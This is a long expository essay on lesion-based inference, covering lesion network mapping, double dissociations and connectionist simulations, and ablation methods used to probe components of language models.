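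*L*(*r*) = *C*(*i*₁, *r*) + *C*(*i*₂, *r*) + … + *C*(*i*ₙ, *r*)

The patients determine only which rows of the correlation table are averaged, and every study with the same reference scans uses the same table. Suppose that one region, a hub, has a correlation of 0.5 with every other region, while the rest have correlations of 0.1 with one another. Twenty lesions scattered outside the hub will give an average of 0.5 at the hub and less than 0.15 everywhere else. This is true whether the twenty patients have migraine or a stutter, and it would be true of twenty places outside the hub chosen at random.

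Real tables are less simple, but van den Heuvel and colleagues found the same tendency in them. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, the map already correlated at more than 0.62 with the plain sum of all the rows. They also took the lesions from a study of patients who had lost the sense of controlling their own actions and shuffled them 1,000 times. The shuffled maps usually looked very similar to the original, with a median correlation of at least 0.75. Of 102 published networks, 78 significantly resembled the sum of the rows.

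Some of their other figures are less damaging than they sound. Correlations between published networks averaged 0.40 in absolute value, so a typical pair shares only about 16 per cent of its variation. This is a lot for unrelated disorders, but the maps are far from identical. They also report that nine basic properties of the table explain 93 per cent of the variation in the networks for which they had lesion data. But two maps can combine the same nine properties in very different proportions. Lesions in the visual system, for instance, would give a map of the visual network, and the nine properties would explain that map too. Their most telling result is that 70 of 78 networks did no better than random lesions, even by a lenient standard.

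### The replies

Fox and Shan Siddiqi, a psychiatrist who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, posted a reanalysis in February 2026. Their main argument, according to *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), is that they had long known about the overlap and corrected for it. They compare the lesions that cause a symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms, and keep only the connections that differ. Siddiqi says the critics did not do this. Van den Heuvel answers that no further test can repair a method that takes all its networks from one table.

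Siddiqi and Fox seem right that a comparison can in principle remove what all the maps have in common. Van den Heuvel and colleagues object that a large mixture of other lesions gives roughly the sum of the rows, so the comparison only tests whether a map differs from that sum. But this is a sensible test if the worry is that every map is just the sum.

A map can pass the comparison too easily. In about 500,000 simulated lesions, van den Heuvel and colleagues found that even modest overlap among the lesions in a group usually produced a significant network, although no symptom was involved. Real strokes overlap because they follow the arteries. Passing the comparison may therefore show only that the lesions cluster, which would be another form of the problem with the hundred patients.

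In a preprint, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter test. They move each lesion to a random place, keeping its size and shape, and make the moved lesions overlap about as much as the real ones did. They do this 10,000 times and keep only the regions where the real map stands out from the random ones. The visual cortex passed this test for visual deficits, the hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex passed for amnesia, and the putamen, a deep structure involved in movement, passed for stuttering. No region passed for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or for artificial lesions. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* uses a similar test on patients with depression, randomising the places where each patient has lost tissue and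 leaving the reference table unchanged.

These results count against the claim that the method can only return the same network, but they are weaker evidence for particular networks. The visual cortex result is a good check on the method, but it isn't a discovery because the answer was already known. The migraine data covered only 11 places, so the test might have missed a real effect. Lesions moved to random places no longer follow the arteries, so a better comparison would use real strokes of similar size in the same arterial territories, from patients without the symptom. Boes already recommends well-matched comparison groups, and this seems the most promising reply to the critique.

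He also suggests checking whether the networks predict symptoms in new patients. Whether they do is disputed. In *Reply*, Salvalaggio, De Filippo De Grazia and colleagues (2021) defend their earlier study, in which the network maps did poorly at predicting stroke patients' deficits in language, vision, movement, attention and memory. Proponents of the maps had answered that the maps did much better when they ran the analysis their own way. But by the proponents' own account, the maps then predicted deficits about as well as the location of the lesion did. Boes says his laboratory often finds some improvement over location, which would be better evidence that the network step adds something.

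Such disagreements are possible partly because researchers can make different choices in their analyses. Cohen and Fox (2020), in *Reply*, had already accepted that the number of healthy people in the reference set and the threshold for calling two places connected were two of these choices, or "researcher degrees-of-freedom". With 1,000 people, even a very weak correlation can be statistically reliable. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that, at a common threshold, 64 per cent of the brain counted as connected to a typical artificial lesion.

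A published network that has not been tested against random or matched lesions is therefore poor evidence about the disorder it is named after. Fox says that, as a clinician, he cares most about whether the maps help patients, and the trials may show that they do. But stimulating a hub might relieve a symptom even if the hub had no special connection with that disorder. The networks that pass the stricter tests deserve more confidence, but they still come from healthy people's brains. Finding out whether a distant region has stopped working properly in the patients requires measuring its activity in those patients.

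## Does a double dissociation show that two abilities have separate machinery?

Lesion maps are supposed to show which parts of the brain an ability depends on. Psychologists have also used patients to investigate whether two abilities rely on the same mechanism, which can be done without a map. Their best-known evidence is the double dissociation, a pair of patients with opposite deficits.

### What the pattern rules out

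Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. As Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation*, he argued that even if the same damage had no effect on telling things apart by touch, this would not show that the damaged tissue serves vision and not touch, because the visual task might be easier to disrupt. Karl Lashley had reported that rats struggled with a complex maze after losing more than 15 per cent of their cortex but could still run a simpler one after losing as much as half, which is no reason to think that rats have a separate region for complex mazes. Teuber's objection loses its force if a lesion somewhere else impairs touch and spares vision, because the visual task can't be the easier one to disrupt in both cases.

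Two patients, H.M. and K.F., had opposite memory problems. H.M. could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory was intact, but he couldn't store new events. K.F., who had a severe head injury, learned pairs of words normally, yet when he heard two digits he could recall only the first. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. H.M.'s case is consistent with that theory, but K.F.'s contradicts it. When Elizabeth Warrington first described K.F. to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that such a patient was theoretically impossible. K.F.'s case alone might have shown only that repeating digits is more easily disrupted than long-term learning, but that is unlikely because H.M. could repeat digits and couldn't store new events.

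In 1988 Shallice showed that the argument from double dissociation works only if researchers compare the right scores. When a single system performs two tasks, performance on task 1 might hold up well until the damage is severe and then collapse, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, who has lost 30 per cent of the system | 95% | 70% |
| B, who has lost 80 per cent of the system | 5% | 20% |

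Two patients who differ only in how much of the same system they have lost can appear to show a double dissociation. Patient A does better at task 1 than at task 2, and patient B shows the reverse. Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts. A sign of one is that A does better than B on both tasks.

A stricter pattern, in which patient A beats patient B on task 1 and B beats A on task 2, rules out this explanation. Let *r* be the amount of the system that a patient has left, and let *f*₁(*r*) and *f*₂(*r*) be the scores on the two tasks, neither of which falls as *r* rises. The first result means that *f*₁(*r*A) > *f*₁(*r*B), so A must have more left than B. By the same reasoning, the second result means that B must have more left than A. Both can't be true, so the amount of damage to a single system can't explain both patients' scores. Researchers should therefore compare the patients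 with each other on each task, not just compare each patient's two scores.

Two tasks can doubly dissociate even if the systems they use overlap heavily and differ in only one part. The tasks may even use exactly the same parts to different degrees. Naming a faint picture of a dog takes good eyesight and very little vocabulary, while naming an okapi in a clear photograph takes a larger vocabulary and less acute eyesight. Slightly blurred vision would impair the first task and a slightly reduced vocabulary would impair the second, yet both tasks need both abilities. Shallice also pointed out that two patients with blind spots in different places form a perfect double dissociation. One can see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other the reverse. Yet the cells responsible are neighbours on a continuous map of the visual field, not separate modules.

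### The locality assumption

Inferring a part's function from a deficit also requires assuming that the undamaged parts of the system continue to function as they did before the damage. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that neuropsychologists generally rely on it. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, described it more bluntly as more or less equating the function of a lesioned structure with the defects of the damaged brain.

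The assumption fails in the finches whose song broke down when one brain area went silent, but only for a day or two. Farah was concerned with systems whose parts constantly influence one another, in which the failure may last. One of her examples was a network that she and James McClelland had built to model patients who know much less about living things than about man-made objects. The network stored what a thing looks like in one group of units and what it does or is for in another. Its knowledge of living things relied mostly on the visual units, while its knowledge of man-made objects drew on the two groups more evenly. Damage to the visual units therefore impaired knowledge of living things most, although no part of the network was reserved for living things.

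The same damage also made the network worse at retrieving what living things do, even though the damaged units didn't store that information. In the intact network, the two groups of units reinforced each other. The network represented a living thing with many visual units and only a few functional ones, which couldn't settle into the right pattern without support from the visual units. Someone who made the locality assumption would conclude that the lesion had destroyed a store of all knowledge about living things.

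Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how Farah's networks violate the assumption. The answer seems to depend on what "function as before" means. Each surviving unit functions as before in the sense that it still combines its inputs by the same rule. But its inputs are different, so its output is too, as in Gregory's radio. A researcher who sees only the behaviour of the whole system needs the assumption to hold in the stronger sense, that outputs stay the same, and in that sense it fails.

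*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on Farah's paper, pointed out that many neuropsychologists had already given up the strong version of the locality assumption. It added that one can reject locality without accepting that the brain spreads every piece of knowledge over many units. According to Davies, researchers in this tradition usually assume something weaker, which Max Coltheart called subtractivity. Under this assumption, damage can remove components or the connections between them, but it can't add new ones. This allows for patients using intact components in unusual ways, and it makes the inference from a deficit less direct, because the researcher must work out how the remaining components would behave together.

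### Opposite deficits without separate parts

In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) lesioned a small electrical circuit that could do two tasks. In repetition, it received a stream of *a*s and *b*s and reproduced each letter as it arrived. In rehearsal, it kept producing the letter it had received at a given moment, regardless of the other letters. They cut each wire in turn and damaged each component in one or more ways.

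| Result | Number of lesions |
|---|---|
| Repetition lost, rehearsal intact | 5 |
| Rehearsal lost, repetition intact | 9 |
| Both lost | 16 |

The circuit that produced these results was a flip-flop, the basic memory element of a digital computer, built from two AND gates, two OR gates and three NOT gates. Insofar as it has larger parts, one lets letters in and the other holds the current letter in a loop, and both tasks use both parts. The standard reading of the results wrongly divides the circuit into a repetition module, a rehearsal module, and some shared part that chooses between them.

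Half of the misleading pattern comes from breaking the loop, which ruins rehearsal because nothing holds the letter once the input has stopped. Repetition survives because the output can still follow each new letter. The other half comes from the five lesions that abolished only repetition. They left the output stuck on *b* after the first *b* arrived, which prevents repetition, where the letter keeps changing, but not rehearsal, where the circuit has to hold a single letter.

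Shallice's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that damage reduces a single quantity. Chater and Ganis point out that even one AND gate can break in many different ways. Two broken gates may give the right answer for the same number of inputs and still have completely different effects on the circuit. The double dissociation does reflect a real difference, since the wires that close the loop matter to rehearsal and not to repetition. But it shows only that the tasks' requirements differ somewhere, and the diagram with two modules would still be wrong.

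Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found opposite deficits in a network that had learned to read. Such a network may seem a better guide to brains than a flip-flop, which learns nothing. Plaut wanted to explain the deficits of two real patients. C.A.V. read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while P.W. read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. Each did better than the other on one kind of word, so their scores meet Shallice's stricter condition.

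The network had 32 units for the letters of a word, 98 for features of its meaning and 61 for its sounds. Information passed from letters to meaning, and from meaning to sound, through layers of ten intermediate units. The meaning and sound units also exchanged signals with groups of ten "clean-up" units, which moved an approximate pattern towards the nearest correct one. The network learned 40 words. The only built-in difference between concrete and abstract words was that concrete words had more features of meaning.

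Removing connections from the letters to the intermediate units impaired abstract words more, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning impaired concrete words more. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words have more features, so they make better use of the clean-up connections and depend less on the direct route from the letters. Every word used both sets of connections, so neither set was a module for abstract or concrete words. The two lesions also differed only on average, since random damage at either place could produce either deficit.

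### Are these effects artefacts of small networks?

C. C. Wood produced the earliest counterexample of this kind in 1978, when he ran lesion experiments on a small distributed memory, a network that spreads each stored item over many units. He seemed to have found double dissociations in a system with no modules. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks Wood's network was too small to show this. In a network with very few units, a single unit can matter so much to a particular item that it acts as a module, and the double dissociation then appears because the network isn't really distributed.

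Bullinaria and Nick Chater tested this idea in 1995. In a later version, Bullinaria trained a network with 10 input, 100 intermediate and 10 output units on some items that followed a rule and others that were exceptions. When he removed connections at random, the regular items survived longer than irregular items that had been equally common in training. He and Chater had found much the same when they removed units, shrank all the connections or added noise to them. Small networks sometimes lost their regular items first, but this reversal disappeared in larger networks, leaving only a single dissociation.

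A simple measure can indicate whether a network is large enough. Each output unit adds up contributions from the intermediate units, so the share that comes from intermediate unit *j* is

*C* = *c*(*j*) / [*c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*n*)]

If *C* is much less than 1, removing unit *j* hardly changes the output. But some contributions are negative, so a single one can be larger than the whole sum, and removing it can reverse the answer. This was common in a network with 30 intermediate units and rare in one with 100. Bullinaria concluded that a reliable simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly requires.

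This is a strong objection to Wood. It is weaker against Plaut, whose result arises systematically because abstract and concrete words make different demands on the two sets of connections. A larger network with the same layout would presumably show the same result, although random lesions at one site might vary less in their effects. Bullinaria accepts the result, says the only disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged locations "modules", and suggests that researchers avoid the word. But the dispute also concerns what psychologists can infer from the deficits. A psychologist who saw the two deficits and concluded that one lesion had destroyed the machinery for concrete words would be wrong on any definition of a module.

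Bullinaria also found an exception to his rule when irregular items are much more common in training than regular ones. Their frequency then makes up for their irregularity, and the two kinds of item become about equally robust. Which kind suffers more depends on the type of damage, for instance whether he removed units or connections. He concluded that damage spread across a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. This matters for real patients because irregular words, such as "went" and "had", tend to be common.

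Chance may also produce double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism, in which the apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random often enough, some lesions will hurt one kind of item much more than the other, and some will do the reverse. Something similar could happen with patients, because those with the most striking contrasts become famous. A reader who knows only about C.A.V. and P.W. can't tell how many patients read both kinds of word equally badly.

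### Evidence rather than proof

Davies thinks these counterexamples refute a rule that neuropsychologists never needed, because no theory in any science follows logically from the data. He remarks that nobody writes papers questioning what data in general can prove, or whether reaction times mean much. In his view, researchers who argue from a double dissociation to separate components are making an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the theory that would best explain the evidence.

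His account of how researchers ought to reason is convincing, but his history may be a little generous to them. Teuber himself wrote that "conclusive proof" requires a double dissociation. Shallice complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate systems as "almost having the force of a logical inference". So the critics were attacking a real habit, even if few people would have defended it as a rule.

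If a double dissociation is evidence rather than proof, its strength depends on how much more likely it is under one theory than under another. The simulations show that a shared mechanism can produce a double dissociation more easily than most psychologists had supposed, so the evidence is weaker than it seemed. K.F.'s case is still strong evidence against the theory that long-term memory depends entirely on short-term memory, because that theory, as it stood, gave no reason to expect a patient like him. But it is much weaker evidence for any particular theory of how the two kinds of memory are arranged.

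Both sides seem to have ended up near this position. Chater later wrote that double dissociations are not, as a general principle, a reliable guide to the structure of the mind, but that each piece of evidence from patients should be considered on its merits. His example was a patient who could read most words but no invented ones, which is hard to explain with some network models. On the other side, Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) used models of spelling to argue that damage still gives useful constraints when a network's modules have blurred boundaries. In practice, a researcher has to build the rival models, damage them, and see which of them fails as the patients do.

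### Aphasia tests for language models

A psychologist who compares H.M. with K.F. has to assume that the two men's memories were organised the same way before their injuries. Researchers studying language models don't need this assumption, because they can make one lesion, restore the model and then make another. In 2026 several groups damaged language models and scored the results with tests or categories from research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

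In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) studied five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer of these models contains seven main tables of weights, four in its attention heads and three in its MLP layer. They set either a random quarter, half or three quarters of the weights in one table of one layer to zero, or all of them, and gave the model 20 short language tasks. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked a total of 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, missing function words and false starts.

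Damage to MLP weights produced at least one symptom in 59.4 per cent of answers, and damage to attention weights in 56.8 per cent. The two kinds of damage differed more reliably in their mix of symptoms than in this overall rate. MLP damage led relatively often to vague, formulaic or irrelevant text, while attention damage led relatively often to errors that the test classes as problems of fluency or sound. The distance between the two symptom profiles, calculated from the differences in all the symptom rates, was 3.73 percentage points. Removing a whole table increased the distance to 8.05 points.

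MLP lesions might simply be larger, which would make the contrast a resource artefact. To check this, Roll and colleagues compared lesions that produced similar numbers of symptoms or answers of similar length, and the contrast remained. It also appeared in all five models and with a different scoring program, although the details for single symptoms changed with the scorer. They say they couldn't match the two kinds of lesion perfectly for overall effect.

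These controls give good reason to believe that the two kinds of damage have different effects in small models. But a difference of a few points between averages is far from the selective losses of H.M. and K.F., and it doesn't show that MLP layers handle meaning while attention heads handle fluency. Roll and colleagues describe each profile as a controlled stress test rather than a record of what the component normally does. It also isn't clear how far the result extends to larger models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a table from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the two kinds of damage showed different effects only when applied to several layers at once.

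*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for much more specific deficits. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, who had retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier sorted text into five types, including Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and "model scrambles", meaning the kinds of garbage that only machines produce. They then looked for a set of attention heads whose removal would make a model's answer resemble a chosen type:

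1. Remove each head on its own and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then considers the chosen type.
2. Remove heads together, in that order, until the probability exceeds one half.
3. Put back every head that the effect turns out not to need.

Across 11 models, the search found lesions that produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 attempts, and lesions that produced Wernicke-like answers in 17 of 22. Where it found both for the same model and story, the pair looks like a double dissociation between grammar and meaning. The paper's abstract concludes that language functions "can be successfully isolated to discrete structural circuits".

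The paper's other results make this hard to accept. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and story shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times what chance would give. A head whose removal made an answer more Broca-like usually also made it more Wernicke-like. Most importantly, the type of deficit didn't carry over to other tasks. The lesioned models wrote badly in general, but the classifier assigned only one of 184 answers to new prompts to the type that the lesion was supposed to cause.

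A "Broca lesion" found in this way is therefore rather like a Donkey Kong transistor, because its label describes the result of one test. The search made this likely by trying many combinations of heads and keeping whichever gave the desired result on a single answer. A neurologist would expect a patient with Broca's aphasia to have the same difficulty describing a sandwich as telling a fairy tale.

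The researchers also calculated a direction in the residual stream that separates a given type of aphasic transcript from healthy ones, and removed it from the lesioned models. This stopped 53 of the 54 successful lesions from giving the intended type of answer. Removing a random direction as a control stopped 50 or 51 of them, and nearly all the answers became scrambles instead of normal speech, so the first result didn't show that the researchers had found the mechanism. The deficits were evidently so fragile that almost any disturbance changed them.

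Adding such a direction to an undamaged model worked better than removing heads. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type in 44 of 76 answers for Broca's aphasia and 44 of 77 for Wernicke's. Adding the other type's direction produced the intended type much less often. So the models have internal states that distinguish the two styles of speech, which isn't surprising, since the researchers derived the directions from patients' transcripts. This is evidence about what information the models represent, but it doesn't identify a part that normally produces grammar or keeps speech coherent.

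### Do damaged models fail as patients do?

To test whether models and brains break down in similar ways, Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 responses from patients and healthy speakers on the same list of symptoms. Meaning was unclear in 45.2 per cent of the human responses and 14.4 per cent of the models' answers. The models got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4 per cent of answers, compared with 10.9 per cent for people. In a smaller sample scored by experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

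Roll and colleagues take this as evidence that the patterns of human aphasia come from how the brain happens to be organised, not from the structure of language. They may be right, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the brain's organisation from the effects of several other differences between the models and people. The models had never spoken aloud, and the researchers had them always choose the most probable next token, which is known to encourage repetition. The results are clearer evidence against inferring from a few matching symptoms that a lesioned model "has" Broca's aphasia.

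Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They used Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters, inside a system that could also process pictures. They multiplied a proportion of the weights in one layer by random amounts, then had the system name pictures and complete sentences. For each disturbance, they recorded the proportions of different kinds of error, such as semantic errors ("goat" for a sheep) and phonemic errors ("sheeb").

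They had already fitted equations that use a stroke patient's errors to predict the amount of damage in each of 24 brain regions. The picture-naming equations came from 214 patients and the sentence-completion equations from 184. They put the model's errors into these equations to get an imaginary brain lesion for the model. Then they found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's and checked whether those patients' real lesions resembled the imaginary one more closely than the lesions of five random patients did. They did for 67 per cent of the disturbances in picture naming and 68 per cent in sentence completion, compared with about half expected by chance.

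The reported probabilities of getting such results by chance are below 1 in 10²³. These calculations treat some 2,000 disturbances of one model as independent, even though many were variations on the same lesion. The size of the effect is a better guide. On average, matching the patients by their errors improved the correlation between imaginary and real lesions by only 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentences.

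A deeper problem is that the comparison uses only the proportions of different errors that the language model makes. The equations learned from patients which brain lesions tend to go with which proportions, and they use this to assign a lesion to the model. A program that chose its errors at random in the same proportions as Vicuna would get exactly the same score. The match therefore shows that the damaged model sometimes makes a human-like mixture of errors, but not whether its layers resemble regions of the brain.

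Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Semantic errors in the model led to imaginary damage in the lower of the brain's two main language pathways, and phonemic errors to damage in the upper one, as in patients. They note that this arrangement may come from the patients' data and not from the model. They also say that similar behaviour doesn't imply similar mechanisms, although elsewhere they describe lesion data from patients as "ground truth" for language models. (Two of them have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.)

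The results that don't depend on the equations are more informative about the model. Semantic errors were most common when the damage was in layers 8 to 20 of 40, and damage to the first five layers had comparatively little effect. Roll and colleagues found almost the opposite in their smaller models, where early layers mattered most and damage to the last 30 per cent of the layers had hardly any effect. The two groups used different models, tasks and kinds of damage, so neither result safely supports a general claim about what early layers do.

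Fridriksson and colleagues propose reversing the procedure as a better test. They would start from individual patients and look for the disturbances to the model that reproduce each patient's errors. If patients with semantic problems consistently matched damage to one set of layers, and patients with phonemic problems matched damage to another, the model would at least have its own double dissociation, one that didn't depend on equations fitted to human brains. The usual objections to double dissociations would still apply, but the researchers could examine the layers directly to find out which explanation was right.

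## How does the way a component is removed change the answer?

In monkeys, removing part of the frontal lobe by suction had different effects from killing its cells with a toxin. The toxin was clearly the better method there, but the best method for a language model is harder to identify. A surgeon can remove tissue without replacing it, but a model's later layers always take in some number from each component. A researcher who ablates a component therefore has to choose a value to replace its output, even if that value is zero.

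### Four kinds of ablation

Suppose that a component, such as an attention head, outputs *A*(*x*) when the model receives the input *x*. Let *M*(*x*) be the model's prediction, and *M*(*x*, *a*) its prediction when a researcher overwrites the component's output with the value *a*. The main kinds of ablation differ only in the choice of *a*:

- zero ablation: *a* = 0
- mean ablation: *a* = E[*A*(*X*)], the component's average output over a set of inputs
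- resample ablation: *a* = *A*(*X*′), its output on another input, *X*′, drawn at random
- optimal ablation: *a* = *â*, the constant that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))]

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. Li and Janson proposed the fourth kind in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They find the constant by starting from the mean and changing it in small steps that reduce the loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of explaining models, uses the same procedure.

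A worked example shows how much the choice can matter. A model has to choose between "is" and "are". One head outputs 11 if the subject is plural and 9 if it is singular. A later layer subtracts 10 from this and adds any evidence from other heads. The model answers "are" if the total is positive, answers "is" if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. In 60 of 100 prompts, the other heads supply weak evidence of their own, +0.5 for a plural subject and −0.5 for a singular one. In the remaining 40 they supply none. The table gives the number of correct answers for one set of prompts in which half the subjects are plural and another in which 80 per cent are. (For optimal ablation, the loss is simply the number of errors.)

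| Ablation | Value given to the head | Correct, 50% plural | Correct, 80% plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Zero | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Resample | 9 or 11, from another prompt | 50 | 68 |
| Mean | 10 in the first set, 10.6 in the second | 80 | 80 |
| Optimal | for example 10 and 10.2 | 80 | 92 |

The head supplies a constant of 10, which the later layer subtracts, and a deviation of +1 or −1, which carries the information. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads in these terms and notes that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the first set, removing the deviation reduces the number of correct answers by 20. Zero ablation reduces it by a further 30, because without the constant the total is always far below zero and the model always answers "is".

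Resample ablation also gives 50 correct answers in the first set, but for a different reason. It keeps the constant, but the value from the other prompt outweighs the weak evidence from the other heads, so the model gives the answer that suits the other prompt. In the second set, using the mean also causes errors. The mean of 10.6 is just high enough to cancel the weak evidence for a singular subject, so the model always answers "are", while a value of 10.2 does not cancel it.

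Depending on how it is removed, the same head seems to account for anywhere from 8 to 80 correct answers on the same prompts. Zero ablation also removes the head's average output, which mean ablation leaves in place, so the two lesions differ in more than strength.

### Lost information and disruption

During training, the later layer in the example only received values near 10 from this head. When a researcher replaces that value with 0, the model enters an internal state that never occurred in training, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Because of this off-distribution problem, the measured deficit combines the effect of losing the head's information with the effect of giving the later layer an unfamiliar value.

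Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can happen in two ways. The replacement may make the model respond as if the input were different, as in the resampling example, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce a state unlike any from training. They also think the usual account of the off-distribution problem is imprecise. The values of the other units in a layer almost determine the value of any one unit, so nearly every replacement creates a combination that never occurred in training, but many such combinations do no harm. Conversely, a value taken from another prompt can cause spoofing even though it is normal for the component.

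The argument for optimal ablation starts from the fact that none of the four replacement values depends on the current input, so all four remove the component's information completely. Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest loss. A method that draws its replacement at random can't do better, because its loss is the average over the values it might draw. So if another method gives a larger deficit, the removal of information can't explain the difference.

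Li and Janson measured the difference by ablating each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0 per cent of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 11.1 per cent of that under zero ablation. By this measure, disruption accounted for nearly nine tenths of the apparent effect of zeroing a typical component.

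The comparison also included counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a closely matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, here the names. Many researchers prefer this method because the replacement fits the rest of the sentence. But they have to construct matched prompts for each task, and the replacement can still carry information about the original prompt because the two prompts share most of their words. Optimal ablation ranked the components much as counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

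Li and Janson's argument seems right, but only about how well the model could do without the component's information. The best constant carries no information about the current input, but it carries some about the task, because a search fitted it to the task. In the second set of prompts, 10.2 works well partly because it favours the more common answer. More importantly, the head contributes the constant of 10 to the intact model, and mean and optimal ablation leave it in place, so neither method can detect a part that only supplies a constant.

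Another possible solution is to switch off components at random during training, so that zero becomes a normal value. Li and Janson accept that this would make zero ablation more accurate, but object that it produces a different model. Components trained this way also tend to duplicate one another's functions, which makes it harder to find out what any one of them does.

The distinction between a constant and a deviation also explains how ablation can disagree with activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. In the "is" and "are" example, patching the head from a singular prompt to a plural one changes the total by 2, while zeroing it changes the total by 11. In the preprint *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves for a simplified model that patching measures the contrast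 between two inputs, ablation measures the absolute level on one, and neither sets a limit on the other. Suppose that two heads each add 2 to a score on one prompt and −0.5 on another, and that the sign of the score decides the answer. Patching either head from the first prompt into the second raises the score from −1 to 1.5 and reverses the answer, while zeroing either head raises it only to −0.5 and leaves the answer the same.

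### How often does the choice matter?

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less in models whose components have an average output near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the effects of ablating the 1 per cent of units most involved in each of many grammatical patterns. In five model families, the deficits under the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, the one model whose average activations are often far from zero. The experiment probably doesn't show mean ablation at its best, because the researchers gave every unit the same value, an average over all the units in the model. That value may be as unusual for a particular unit as zero is.

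Several preprints from 2026 compare the methods on a smaller scale:

- In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 per cent with zeros and by 36.3 per cent with means. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent.
- *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small came out as the most important component for recalling facts under both methods, although the size of the effect depended on the method.
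- In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the neurons most associated with language in a model with 32 billion parameters lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points with counterfactual values, but by only 6.2 points with means. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than a point either way.
- Roll and colleagues repeated some of their lesions with average weights instead of zeros. The contrast between attention and MLP damage stayed similar when they used the average of the whole table of weights, and less similar when they used the average of each column.

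Researchers often reach the same conclusion about which parts matter most for a task when they change the removal method, but the size of the deficit may change. They can't assume that the conclusion will hold across methods in a new model without checking, and this assumption looks weakest for GPT-2, on which they have run a great many ablation experiments.

It is also unsafe to choose the method that gives the clearest differences. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads in preliminary tests. It treats a large deficit only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is complete removal. Clearer differences might mean that zero ablation is more sensitive, but they might equally mean that some groups of heads supply larger constants than others.

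### An audit of head ablation

In the preprint *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) checked an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it didn't ablate heads at all.

In each layer of GPT-2, the 12 heads produce separate outputs. The model places these side by side, and a table of weights called the output projection mixes them before the layer adds the result to the residual stream. The program wrongly zeroed one twelfth of the numbers after this mixing. Suppose two heads output 3 and 5, and the projection turns these into their sum, 8, and their difference, −2. Zeroing the 8 removes part of what both heads contributed but removes neither head. The correct method is to zero a head's output before the projection.

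Huang used both methods on each of the 144 heads. In the task, the model sees four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again didn't overlap. This kind of mistake is easy to miss because the faulty program still produces deficits and a ranking of "heads".

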